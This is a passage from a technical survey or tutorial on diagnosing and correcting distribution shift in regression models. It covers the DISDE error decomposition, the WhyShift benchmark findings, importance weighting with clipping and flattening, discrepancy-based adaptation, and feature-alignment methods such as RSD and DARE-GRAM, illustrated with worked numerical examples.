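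Statisticians have developed formal tests for this comparison. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) proposes one for checking the covariate shift assumption. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) reduces the problem to a test of conditional independence. The analyst pools the two samples, adds a variable Z that records which sample each example came from, and tests whether Y still depends on Z once X is known. In the simplest version, the analyst regresses Y on X, Z and their product. The coefficients of Z and the product are 3 and 0 for user B, and −5 and 1 for user C. This version only works if the relationship between X and Y is a straight line in both samples.

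With a large sample, a test will reject equality even if the change is a harmless offset, and with only 20 labels it may miss a change that does real damage. It therefore helps to estimate the size of the change as well. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) interprets the 2020 test's statistic as a measure of the average distance between the two conditional distributions.

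### Dividing the rise in error

Cai and colleagues developed distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), a method that expresses the two kinds of shift in units of prediction error. It needs a model, a loss such as squared error, and labelled examples from both settings. The source and target inputs have densities p(x) and q(x), and the model's average loss at input x is L_S(x) in the source setting and L_T(x) in the target setting.

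To isolate the relationship, the analyst compares L_S with L_T over the same inputs, which is possible only for inputs that occur in both settings. Cai and colleagues therefore average both over a shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large where an input is common in both settings and close to zero where it is rare in either. If the two input distributions are equal, s equals both. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

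1. Inputs: the average of L_S over s, minus its average over p.
2. Relationship: the average of L_T over s, minus the average of L_S over s.
3. Inputs: the average of L_T over q, minus its average over s.

The averages over s cancel when the three are added, which leaves the target error minus the source error.

Suppose that the inputs fall into just two bins:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source inputs | 80% | 20% |
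| Share of target inputs | 20% | 80% |
| Average loss in the source | 1 | 4 |
| Average loss in the target | 1 | 6 |

The source error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and the target error is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0. For both bins, pq/(p + q) is 0.16, so the shared distribution is 50/50. The source losses average 2.5 over this distribution, and the target losses average 3.5. Of the total rise of 3.4, 0.9 comes from moving from the source inputs to the shared distribution, 1.0 from the change in the relationship between inputs and outcome, and 1.5 from moving from the shared distribution to the target inputs.

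No sample from the shared distribution is available, but source and target examples can be weighted to approximate one, using the classifier from the first step. If the classifier is trained on equally many examples from both settings, its estimated probability that an input came from the target is q/(p + q). Multiplying this by p gives s, up to a constant, so each source example is weighted by the probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. In the example, source inputs have weight 0.2 in the low bin and 0.8 in the high bin, and their weighted average loss is (0.8 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 4) / 0.32 = 2.5, as before. Cai and colleagues give a formula that adjusts the weights when the samples differ in size. The losses have to come from examples that the model was not trained on, or overfitting will look like a shift.

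### A remedy for each part

Namkoong's slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, match each of the three terms with a remedy. If the first is large, the target has more of the inputs that were already hard in the source, and reweighting the source data may help. If the second is large, the analyst needs new target data or different input variables. If the third is large, the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, and the analyst should label more of them.

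Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They constructed the shifts themselves, so they knew which kind had occurred. In one case they left education out of the inputs, trained the model on West Virginia and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE assigned 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 percentage points to the three terms, correctly attributing most of the drop to a change in the relationship between the inputs and employment. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginia, reached 70% in Maryland.

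When the training data stopped at age 25, the third term was 17.2 points and the other two were close to zero. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, the terms were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points. The third term was again the largest, but reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

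For regression, the relationship term has two components of its own. If the model equals the source mean m_S and the loss is squared error, then at any input

L_T(x) − L_S(x) = (target noise at x − source noise at x) + (m_S(x) − m_T(x))²

A better model can remove only the squared difference between its predictions and the target's conditional mean, not the noise variance. Changes in these two parts of the loss can also cancel. If the target's conditional mean differs from the model's predictions by a constant 0.6, and the noise variance is 0.64 instead of 1, the expected loss is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 at every input, as in the source. The relationship term is then zero, although the predictions are off by 0.6 on average. The mean residual would reveal this offset, so the attribution does not replace the residual checks.

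### Where the attribution misleads

The size of the relationship term depends on which inputs the analyst averages over. In the two-bin example, the loss rises by 2 in the high bin and stays the same in the low bin. The average rise is 0.4 over the source inputs and 1.0 over the shared distribution. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a split that averages over all target inputs, which gives 1.6. The relationship term therefore accounts for 12%, 29% or 47% of the total rise in loss, and all three shares are valid.

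The third term can also contain error caused by a changed relationship, because it uses the target's losses. For example, a user with user C's steeper line and readings from N(8,1) has an error of 11. The model fits the source perfectly, so the error would have stayed at 1 if the line had not changed. But DISDE assigns only 2.7 of the rise of 10 to the relationship and 7.3 to the inputs, because the two lines are furthest apart at high readings, where the shared distribution has little weight. A large third term is therefore not evidence that the relationship is stable, though it does correctly identify where to collect more labels.

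The method does not apply if the source and target inputs don't overlap, because they then have no shared distribution. The estimates become noisy long before the overlap disappears, because most target examples get weights near zero. If the readings follow N(5,1) in the source and N(8,1) in the target, 100 labelled target examples are worth only about 20 equally weighted ones. An analyst can calculate this equivalent number for any dataset by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Even in the employment example, the standard error was about 1 point for the relationship term of 6.3 and 0.7 for the first input term of 0.8, so the first input term could easily be zero.

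The kind of shift also depends on which variables X includes. X left out education in the comparison of West Virginia and Maryland, and including it would turn much of the conditional shift into a marginal shift. Adding a missing variable helps the model only if that variable varies in the source. User B takes a drug that no source user takes, so adding the drug to X would make B's shift marginal, but the model would never have seen an input like B's.

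### Satellite images after feature matching

DISDE also works with a network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues used it to find out why domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart, often fails to help. They trained networks to recognise land use in satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards that covered a different mix of regions.

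| Percentage points of accuracy lost | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Features, first term | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Relationship between features and label | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Features, third term | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Domain-adversarial training reduced the loss due to differences in the features, as intended, from 7.4 points to 1.7. But it added 5.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, to the loss from a changed relationship between features and labels, and accuracy on the target images was no better than with ordinary training. Theory predicts this harm when feature alignment matches examples that should stay separate. The evidence comes from one dataset and one method, and from classification rather than regression, but an analyst could run the same check on any network that uses feature alignment.

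### How often the relationship is to blame

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to find out which kind of shift is more common in tabular data. They began with five widely used benchmarks, training on the largest demographic group and testing on the smallest. This model made only slightly more errors than the best model for the smallest group, so the relationship between inputs and outcome was much the same in both groups. Results from such benchmarks are therefore mostly about marginal shift.

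They then built a new benchmark, WhyShift, from US census and traffic data. Its main settings compare states, cities or years, and one artificial setting changes only the mix of ages. All the tasks are classification. The conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, reports these results for one selected target in each setting:

| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to the relationship | R² |
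|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
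| Income of at least $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

A linear fit of models' target accuracy on their source accuracy, across 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each, had a high R² only in the two settings where marginal shift dominated. Under a strong conditional shift, choosing the model that does best in the source is a poor way to find one that does well in the target.

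The paper refers to 169 source-target pairs with accuracy drops of more than 8 points. For 80% of these pairs, the introduction attributes the drop primarily to conditional shift. But the paper later reports that conditional shift accounts for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%. The last two figures are compatible because they use different thresholds, and the 80% may be a rounded summary.

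But the number 169 is probably a mistake. It is the total number of targets in the six natural settings, and one of those targets, New York in 2017, had a drop of only 6.4 points. Also, no whole number of pairs out of 169 rounds to 87.2%. The percentages probably describe a smaller set of pairs with large drops. Liu and colleagues' November 2024 revision has the new title and 60,000 model configurations instead of 86,000. In it, they describe conditional shifts as the most common kind in their benchmark, which all three percentages support.

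In their case study of California and Puerto Rico, they then looked for the cause of the shift. They trained one model on each place, weighting both samples towards the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The disagreement was largest among college-educated people in business and education jobs. These jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so they added a variable for English proficiency from the census survey. With this variable included, the changed relationship reduced accuracy much less, and target accuracy improved for all 22 algorithms. The same variable made no significant difference when they moved the model to South Dakota, so the right remedy depends on the cause of the shift.

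They also tested whether it matters which target examples one labels. Across five types of model, adding 250 labelled cases from the region of disagreement improved accuracy more than adding 250 random cases from Puerto Rico. But they had 4,000 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to find that region with. An analyst who could label only 250 would have to use some of them to look for the region, and would find it less reliably.

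This study could easily be repeated for regression. Income and taxi times are numbers that Liu and colleagues split at a threshold to make two classes, and DISDE works with squared error without modification. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) also provides regression datasets with shifts, taken from weather prediction and power consumption. The percentages from WhyShift should not be carried over to regression, because error rates don't measure changes in the mean that leave an example on the same side of the threshold.

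*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) comes closest to a regression counterpart. It applies the optimal-transport method of Chen and Xia to a network that predicts the temperature at which a mutated enzyme loses its stability. The network was trained on the largest enzyme family and made predictions for 179 others. For each of these, the method gives an upper bound on the absolute error and splits the bound into one part for the shift in inputs and another for the shift in the relationship between inputs and outputs. The actual errors were mostly just below the bounds. However, the method splits the bound rather than the error itself, and it compares outputs at different inputs, so it cannot reliably distinguish a case like user A from one like user D.

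*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) partly qualifies the findings of WhyShift. It analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments, and tried to predict the result at one site from the data at another. Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and similar variables did not explain the differences between sites, so conditional shift was present here too. But on a standardised scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the input shift, and the size of the input shift could often serve as an upper limit for it.

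That can't be true of prediction models in general, since user B has no input shift. If it were, comparing the inputs would give a rough idea of the conditional shift before anyone collected labels. Jin and colleagues limit the claim to settings like theirs, where every site tries to follow the same protocol and the differences come from many small accidents. A new sensor or a new patient group is a single large change, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern. The outcomes they study are also mostly treatment effects, not prediction errors.

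### Subgroups and variables

An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. If one target user in ten has B's offset of 3 and the rest are like the source users, the overall error rises only from 1 to 1.9, but the error for the affected users is 10. Singh and colleagues describe a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. This small difference could come entirely from one group of patients.

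To use SHIFT, the analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup size of concern and the largest tolerable rise in loss. One test then checks whether a change in the inputs has raised the loss by more than that amount in any subgroup of at least that size. A second test does the same for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The tests are separate because the two shifts may affect different people, who need different corrections. Setting a tolerance avoids alarms about changes too small to matter. Each test only has to establish that such a subgroup exists, so it needs less data than identifying all the subgroup's members would.

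If a test finds a problem, the analyst uses the second stage to look for the variables responsible. For a change in the relationship, the analyst assumes that the target outcome depends only on the source model's prediction and one candidate variable, or a small set of them, and checks whether this accounts for the rise in loss in every subgroup. Suppose that a pulse model includes age and sex, and that exertion is 3 higher than predicted only among people over 60. A correction based on the source prediction and age would explain the errors in every subgroup, while one based on the source prediction and sex would leave large errors among older people. The analyst could then correct the predictions only for people over 60.

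The second stage keeps a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject it. With few labels, the tests reject very few variables, so most remain possible explanations. Singh and colleagues leave the final choice to an expert, who may know, for instance, that one hospital has changed how it records a diagnosis.

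## Correcting a shift in the inputs by reweighting

When a change in the inputs accounts for most of the rise in error, the standard correction is importance weighting. The analyst refits the model to the same source examples but gives more weight to those whose inputs are common in the target. This requires unlabelled inputs from the target and the labelled source data, not just the fitted model.

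### The identity behind the weights

Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the densities of the inputs in the source and target. The importance weight of an input is

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Under the covariate shift assumption, the average of any loss over the target equals the average of w(x) times that loss over the source. In the earlier two-bin example, low inputs make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so their weight is 0.25, and high inputs have a weight of 4. The source loss was 1 for low inputs and 4 for high inputs, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 × 4 = 3.4. If the relationship had stayed the same, the target error would have been 3.4 instead of 5.0.

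Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derive the identity from the ratio of the joint densities:

p_T(x,y) / p_S(x,y) = [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × [p_T(y|x) / p_S(y|x)]

Weighting by the whole ratio would correct any shift. The covariate shift assumption sets the second factor to 1, leaving only w(x), which the analyst can estimate without target labels.

To fit a regression model, the analyst minimises the sum of w(x)(y − f(x))² over the source examples. The analyst can also use the same weights to estimate the target error, choose between models or adjust prediction intervals.

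Reweighting cannot make up for inputs that the source data lack. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov and Hang, 2024) points out that if the source and target inputs have no overlap, the error stays above a fixed level no matter how many source examples there are.

### Estimating the weights

Feng and Tian advise against estimating w(x) by estimating the two densities separately and dividing, because dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies its error. The ratio can also be much simpler than either density. For example, if only one of fifty inputs has shifted, the ratio may depend on that input alone.

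A domain classifier, like the one used to compare the inputs in the previous section, estimates the ratio directly. If c(x) is the estimated probability that an input came from the target, then

w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs used to train the classifier. With source readings from N(5,1), target readings from N(8,1) and equal numbers of each, a reading of 7 has a probability of 0.82 of coming from the target, so its weight is 4.5. The probabilities have to be accurate, and not merely on the correct side of one half. At the upper end, small errors matter a great deal: a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99.

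Kernel mean matching finds the weights without a classifier, by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs. Feature alignment uses the same measure. Many sets of weights could match the mean and variance of the inputs, but Feng and Tian explain that with a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian kernel on a bounded set of inputs, only the true density ratio gives a perfect match. In practice the analyst also caps each weight and requires the weights to average about 1.

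### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose again that y = x² plus noise of variance 1 in both settings, and that the analyst fits a straight line to source inputs from N(5,1). This time the target inputs come from N(6,1), a smaller shift than before. The weight is e^(x − 5.5), which is about 0.2 at x = 4 and about 4.5 at x = 7.

| | Fitted line | Where it meets the curve | Source error | Target error |
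|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 10x − 24 | x = 4 and x = 6 | 3 | 8 |
| With weights | 12x − 35 | x = 5 and x = 7 | 8 | 3 |

With plenty of data, weighting finds the best line for the target without using any target labels. The weighted line fits the source less well, because a line can follow the curve closely in only one place.

If the true relationship were the line 2x + 1, both fits would approach it as the sample grew, but the weighted fit would do so more slowly. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) established that, for large samples, the density ratio gives the best weights if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between the two.

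A flexible model can do without weights if it can fit the true relationship, but it may need them otherwise. In a covariate shift simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), the true relationship was y = x³. An unweighted cubic model did as well as a weighted one, while a quadratic model benefited from weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) shows that flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance if they can produce only smooth functions and the true relationship has a jump. The paper proves that in kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of least squares, the weights then determine which approximation the model approaches. Only the density ratio is sure to lead to the best approximation for the target.

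### What large weights cost

The number of equally weighted examples that a weighted sample is worth, calculated earlier for the shared distribution, is called the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the actual number of examples if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one example has nearly all the weight.

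For user A, whose readings come from N(8,1), the weight is e^(3x − 19.5). Take five source examples with readings of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Their weights are about 0.0006, 0.01, 0.2, 4.5 and 90, so the last example has 95% of the total weight and the effective sample size is 1.1. Suppose the true line is 2x + 1 and the first three labels lie exactly on it, but noise lowers the label at 7 by 1 and raises the label at 8 by 1. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 2.1, and weighted least squares gives 3.7.

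A larger sample helps less as the shift grows. For two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are d apart, a large sample of n examples has an effective size of n × e^(−d²). A shift of 1 reduces the effective size to 37% of n, a shift of 2 to 1.8%, and a shift of 3 to about one in 8,100. For user A, the formula gives 1,000 source examples an effective size of 0.12. The effective size of an actual sample is never below 1, so this sample is too small for the formula to apply. Half the total weight should belong to readings above 8, but 1,000 source readings contain only one or two of those on average.

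When the model is correct, this loss brings no benefit. Zhang and colleagues derive the large-sample variance of weighted least squares. For the line 2x + 1 and target inputs from N(6,1), their formula gives an expected target error of about 1 + 3/n without weights and 1 + 8.2/n with them. Weighting therefore increases the error as much as discarding 63% of the data would.

Cortes and Mohri (2013), in *Domain Adaptation and Sample Bias Correction Theory and Algorithm for Regression*, report that reweighting can fail even when the density ratio is exact and both distributions are normal, because a few examples dominate the fit.

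### Clipping and flattening

Clipping sets a maximum weight and reduces every larger weight to it. With a maximum of 4.5, the five examples above count as 2.1 examples instead of 1.1. Inputs with clipped weights then have less influence than they should, so the fit suits a mixture of inputs between the source and the target. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression can still converge faster with a well-chosen maximum than with the exact weights.

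Flattening replaces w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ lies between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). The next table shows its effect on a line fitted to y = x² when the inputs move from N(5,1) to N(8,1).

| λ | Line with unlimited data | Its target error | Effective size of 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x − 24 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 12x − 35 | 35 | 368 |
| 2/3 | 14x − 48 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 16x − 63 | 3 | too few to use |

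Moving towards full weighting brings the line closer to the best one for the target, but leaves fewer effective examples to estimate it from. Lu and colleagues also describe relative weights, p_T(x) / [η p_T(x) + (1 − η) p_S(x)], which cannot exceed 1/η. In their simulation, they fitted a flexible model to 150 source examples of a smooth curve, most of them to the left of the target inputs. Because of noise, the lowest achievable mean squared error was 0.010. The error was 0.145 without weights, 0.020 with flattened weights, 0.016 with relative weights, and 0.013 when they estimated the weights and the model together.

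Choosing λ is hard without target labels. Ordinary cross-validation measures error on held-out source examples, so under covariate shift it gives a biased estimate of target error. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) recommends weighting the held-out losses as well, which removes the bias. But those losses then have the same large weights, so comparisons between values of λ are least reliable when the shift is large.

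Zhang and colleagues fit a model for each of several values of λ, such as 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and average the coefficients. They choose each model's share of the average by minimising an estimate of the target error. This estimate is the squared distance between the averaged model's predictions and the fully weighted model's predictions at the target inputs, plus a penalty for variance. In their simulations with a misspecified model, the average was competitive throughout. Ordinary least squares did well with few examples and noisy outputs, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell.

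They also predicted the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 with a linear model fitted to between 50 and 200 births from 2016. Fully weighted least squares had a larger error than ordinary least squares at all four sample sizes, and clipping the top tenth of the example weights barely helped. Averaging had the smallest error each time. But the differences were small. With 50 examples, full weighting added about 0.003 squared kilograms to the error of ordinary least squares. The relationship between the inputs and birth weight may also have changed between 2016 and 2024, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the shift in the inputs.

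### A discrepancy made for regression

Density ratios try to make the source inputs resemble the target's in every respect, including respects that make no difference to the model. Cortes and Mohri instead measure the difference between the inputs with the discrepancy that Mohri had introduced with Mansour and Rostamizadeh. For a class of models H and a loss L,

disc = largest value, over h and h′ in H, of |average of L(h(x), h′(x)) in the target − average of L(h(x), h′(x)) in the source|

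As in the bound for classifiers, the discrepancy is based on comparing pairs of models, since the true relationship could resemble any of them, so it depends on which models are in H. If H contains only constants, two models differ by the same amount at every input, so the discrepancy is zero however far the inputs have moved. If H contains the lines through the origin with slopes from 1 to 3, two models can differ by as much as 2x. The average of (2x)² is 104 for readings from N(5,1) and 260 for readings from N(8,1), so the discrepancy is 156 for squared loss. It is about 6 for absolute loss.

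Cortes and Mohri choose weights for the source examples that minimise this discrepancy. For straight-line models and squared loss, the weighted inputs need only match the target's mean and mean square, so the weights can be less extreme than the density ratio. *Adaptation Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2019) later replaced the fixed weights with weights that depend on the candidate model.

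A small discrepancy guarantees a good result only if the outputs also agree. Cortes and Mohri treat the outputs as exact functions of the inputs, f_S in the source and f_T in the target, and their guarantees include a second term:

η = smallest value, over h in H, of [largest |f_T(x) − h(x)| over the target inputs + largest |f_S(x) − h(x)| over the source inputs]

This term is small if one model in the class fits both relationships closely at every observed input. It is zero for user A, because the line 2x + 1 fits both. For user B the lines are 3 apart, so if B's readings are the same as the source's, η is 3 even though the discrepancy is zero. As with the last term of the bound for classifiers, computing η requires target labels. Cortes and Mohri state that adaptation requires assuming that the two functions differ little, even if the inputs have almost the same distribution.

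### Linear regression with more knowledge of the target

If the true relationship is linear and has not changed, weights are unnecessary, but knowledge of the target can still reduce the error from a limited sample. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, start from the ordinary least squares fit and shrink its coefficients, most strongly for combinations of inputs that vary little in the target, because errors in those coefficients affect target predictions least. They prove that, under some conditions on the inputs, this estimator's worst-case error beyond the noise is within 25% of the best any method can achieve.

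*Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift* (Hou and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the outputs in the target as well as that of the inputs, perhaps from a census or a disease registry, and that both distributions are normal. It also assumes a linear relationship with the same coefficients and noise variance in the source and the target. Under these conditions, using the target's output distribution improves on ordinary least squares, while importance weighting does not.

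The most accurate of the proposed estimators adds a penalty to the least squares criterion when the mean and variance of the outputs implied by the model differ from the known values. A two-stage version requires less computation. The analyst fits ordinary least squares, then rescales the predictions so that their mean equals the known output mean and their variance equals the known output variance minus the noise variance. When the noise is small compared with the signal, this version is almost as accurate.

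Hou and Zheng intend the rescaling to reduce sampling error, but in the pulse example it would also correct a changed relationship. User C's outputs have a mean of 11 and a variance of 10. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 9. The predictions have a variance of 4, so the analyst stretches them around 11 by a factor of 1.5. The line 2x + 1 becomes 3x − 4, which is C's true line. The same procedure correctly adds 3 to B's predictions and subtracts 6 from D's. It works because there is one input, the noise is unchanged and exertion still rises with the reading. If exertion fell with the reading, the rescaled line would still slope upwards, and with several inputs a mean and a variance are not enough to determine all the coefficients. Analysts also rarely know the distribution of a new user's exertion without having measured any of it.

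### When the relationship has changed

Users B and C have the same distribution of readings as the source, so every weight is 1. Refitting with those weights gives the line 2x + 1 again, and the errors remain 10 for B and 2 for C. Better estimates of the density ratio would not help, because the true ratio is 1.

The source examples get unequal weights, which are the same for users A and D. All the source examples follow 2x + 1, so reweighting them gives the same line, apart from the extra variance. With unlimited data, A's error would stay at 1 and D's at 37.

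Weighting can make predictions worse if the source is a mixture. Suppose 10% of the source examples come from people whose sensors, like D's, read 3 too high, and the data do not record which people these are. Among source readings of 8, about 91% then come from faulty sensors. Weighting for a target with readings from N(8,1) gives more weight to these examples and moves the fitted line towards 2x − 5.

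| User | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.9 | 23.7 |
| D | 10.7 | 6.0 |

These are the errors of the best straight lines with unlimited data, so noisy weights cannot explain the harm to A. Weighting hurts A because the source examples whose inputs look most like A's mostly follow a different relationship between inputs and output. For D, the same examples are the most useful, and weighting nearly halves the error.

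## Aligning learned features when the output is continuous

Reweighting can only use source inputs that resemble the target's, and with images there may be none. If every source picture has a plain background and every target picture a cluttered one, no set of weights makes the two collections alike. Feature alignment can still work because it changes the features a network computes from the pictures. But alignment methods built for classification tend to help less in regression, and some make the predictions worse. *Representation Subspace Distance for Domain Adaptation Regression* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced part of this problem to the scale of the features.

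### Why the size of the features matters

The last layer of a regression network usually computes wᵀz + b, a weighted sum of the features z plus a constant. A classifier's last layer computes one such score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

Suppose that all the features become 10% smaller. If we ignore the constants, a classifier's scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 become 1.8, 0.9 and 0.45, so it still predicts the same class. But a regression network's prediction changes. In the pulse example, let the reading be the only feature, with a weight of 2 and a constant of 1. Shrinking the feature by 10% lowers the prediction at a reading of 5 from 11 to 10 and raises the mean squared error for source users from 1 to 2.04.

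Chen and colleagues found that classification is robust to feature rescaling but regression is not, and that aligning feature distributions changes the features' scale. One reason is that a network can easily lower a discrepancy by shrinking the features. The squared maximum mean discrepancy between the source readings and user A's was 0.90. If the network multiplies every feature by 0.1 and the last layer multiplies its weight by 10, the predictions don't change, but the discrepancy falls to 0.09.

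Shrinking the features also makes the penalty less sensitive to differences that affect predictions. If target features differ from source features by just enough to move the average prediction by 1, the squared discrepancy is 0.047 at the original size and 0.002 after shrinking. In regression, all of the remaining difference carries through to the predictions.

Sim and Kim (2026), in *WhiteCon*, dispute that the features need to keep their size. They trained networks to estimate head angles from photographs of women and then of men, with labels for 5% of the target images, and measured the overall size of each network's features. Without alignment it was 19.8. Chen and colleagues' method stayed closest to this, at 20.9, while matching by maximum mean discrepancy gave 26.4 and a slightly lower error. But doubling a network's features and halving the weights applied to them leaves its predictions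 unchanged, so comparing sizes between networks is weak evidence about whether size matters. The last layer's predictions become less accurate when target features differ in size from source features within the same network, and Sim and Kim's comparison does not measure that difference.

### Matching directions only

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Representation Subspace Distance (RSD), compares the directions in which features vary, regardless of the features' magnitude. For a batch of source images and a batch of target images, RSD finds a set of perpendicular directions (an orthogonal basis) that spans each batch's features. It then computes the angles between the two subspaces and adds a penalty that is zero when the subspaces coincide.

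If a network has two features, and the source batch varies only along the first while the target batch varies along a line at 30° to it, RSD penalises the 30° angle. Scaling all the target features by the same factor leaves this angle unchanged, so shrinking them does not reduce the penalty. A further penalty keeps the main direction in the source paired with the main direction in the target rather than with a minor one.

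For the same reason, RSD cannot correct target features that are too large or too small. The pulse-sensor example has a single feature and therefore only one direction, so the angle is zero for all four users. User A's error stays at 1 and user D's at 37.

*DARE-GRAM* (Nejjar, Wang and Fink, 2023) also describes practical weaknesses of RSD. When two directions are almost equally strong, the basis is nearly arbitrary and the training step becomes unstable. If a batch contains at least as many images as the network has features, both subspaces can fill the whole feature space, leaving no angle to reduce. In the paper's experiments, RSD ran into numerical errors with batches of more than 64 images.

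### Matching half of the least-squares solution

Nejjar and colleagues start from the last layer instead. Put the features in a matrix Z, with one row per example and one column per feature, and the outputs in Y. Ordinary least squares then has the solution

β = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ ZᵀY

The Gram matrix ZᵀZ contains the product of every pair of features, summed over examples, and ZᵀY contains the same sum for each feature and the output. Source and target share one last layer, so the best β for the source should be close to the best β for the target.

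Matching the features does not ensure that the inverse Gram matrices match, because inversion can magnify small differences. If a direction has eigenvalue 0.1 in the source Gram matrix and 0.2 in the target's, the eigenvalues differ by only 0.1, but their inverses are 10 and 5, a difference of 5.

DARE-GRAM aligns the inverses of the source and target features' Gram matrices. The network has 512 features and each batch has 36 images, so each Gram matrix has at most 36 nonzero eigenvalues and cannot be inverted. The method uses a pseudo-inverse instead. It keeps the largest eigenvalues until they account for a chosen share of the total, inverts them and sets the rest to zero. An angle penalty compares the direction of each column of the source pseudo-inverse with that of the same column of the target's, and a scale penalty compares the kept eigenvalues of the two matrices. Training minimises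 the prediction error on the source data plus a weighted sum of the two penalties.

To see how much each part contributes, Nejjar and colleagues trained networks to find the size and position of simple shapes. The target pictures had a piece of Munch's *The Scream* in the background, and the source pictures had either coloured shapes or background noise. The table gives the sum of the mean absolute errors for the three outputs, each scaled from 0 to 1.

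| Training | Colour → Scream | Noise → Scream |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| RSD | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Angles of the Gram matrix | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Angles of its pseudo-inverse | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Scale only | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| DARE-GRAM (pseudo-inverse angles and scale) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Without the inverse, matching angles did almost nothing for the first transfer, which supports the argument from least squares.

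The argument covers only half of the formula. The other half, ZᵀY, captures the relationship between features and output. Computing ZᵀY for the target requires target labels, so DARE-GRAM leaves it unmatched.

The pulse example shows what this omits. If we subtract the averages from the readings and exertion, so that the regression needs no constant, and divide the sums by the number of examples, the Gram matrix is the variance of the readings and ZᵀY is their covariance with exertion.

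| User | ZᵀZ | ZᵀY | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source users | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| User C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Wider readings, same line | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Wider readings, rescaled to match | 1 | 4 | 4 |

User C's steeper line appears only in ZᵀY. The Gram matrices already agree, so both penalties are zero and the error stays at 2.

The last two rows describe someone whose readings follow the source's line but have twice the spread. The Gram matrix and ZᵀY are both four times as large, so the changes cancel and the best slope is still the source's 2. Halving the readings makes the Gram matrices agree but moves the best slope to 4, while the shared last layer still uses 2. If the relationship is linear in the features and has not changed, no matching is needed.

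DARE-GRAM itself uses uncentred features, so it also responds to a change in their average. The mean square of the readings is 26 in the source and 65 for users A and D. Multiplying A's and D's readings by 0.63 reduces their mean square to 26, which lowers D's error from 37 to 1.6 but raises A's from 1 to 36.

### Matching the features for each output

Yang and colleagues' method, COD, avoids a separate matching problem for every output value. It compares P(Z|Y), the distribution of the features Z for a given output Y. It represents this distribution with two operators, which act like matrices but can have infinitely many rows and columns.

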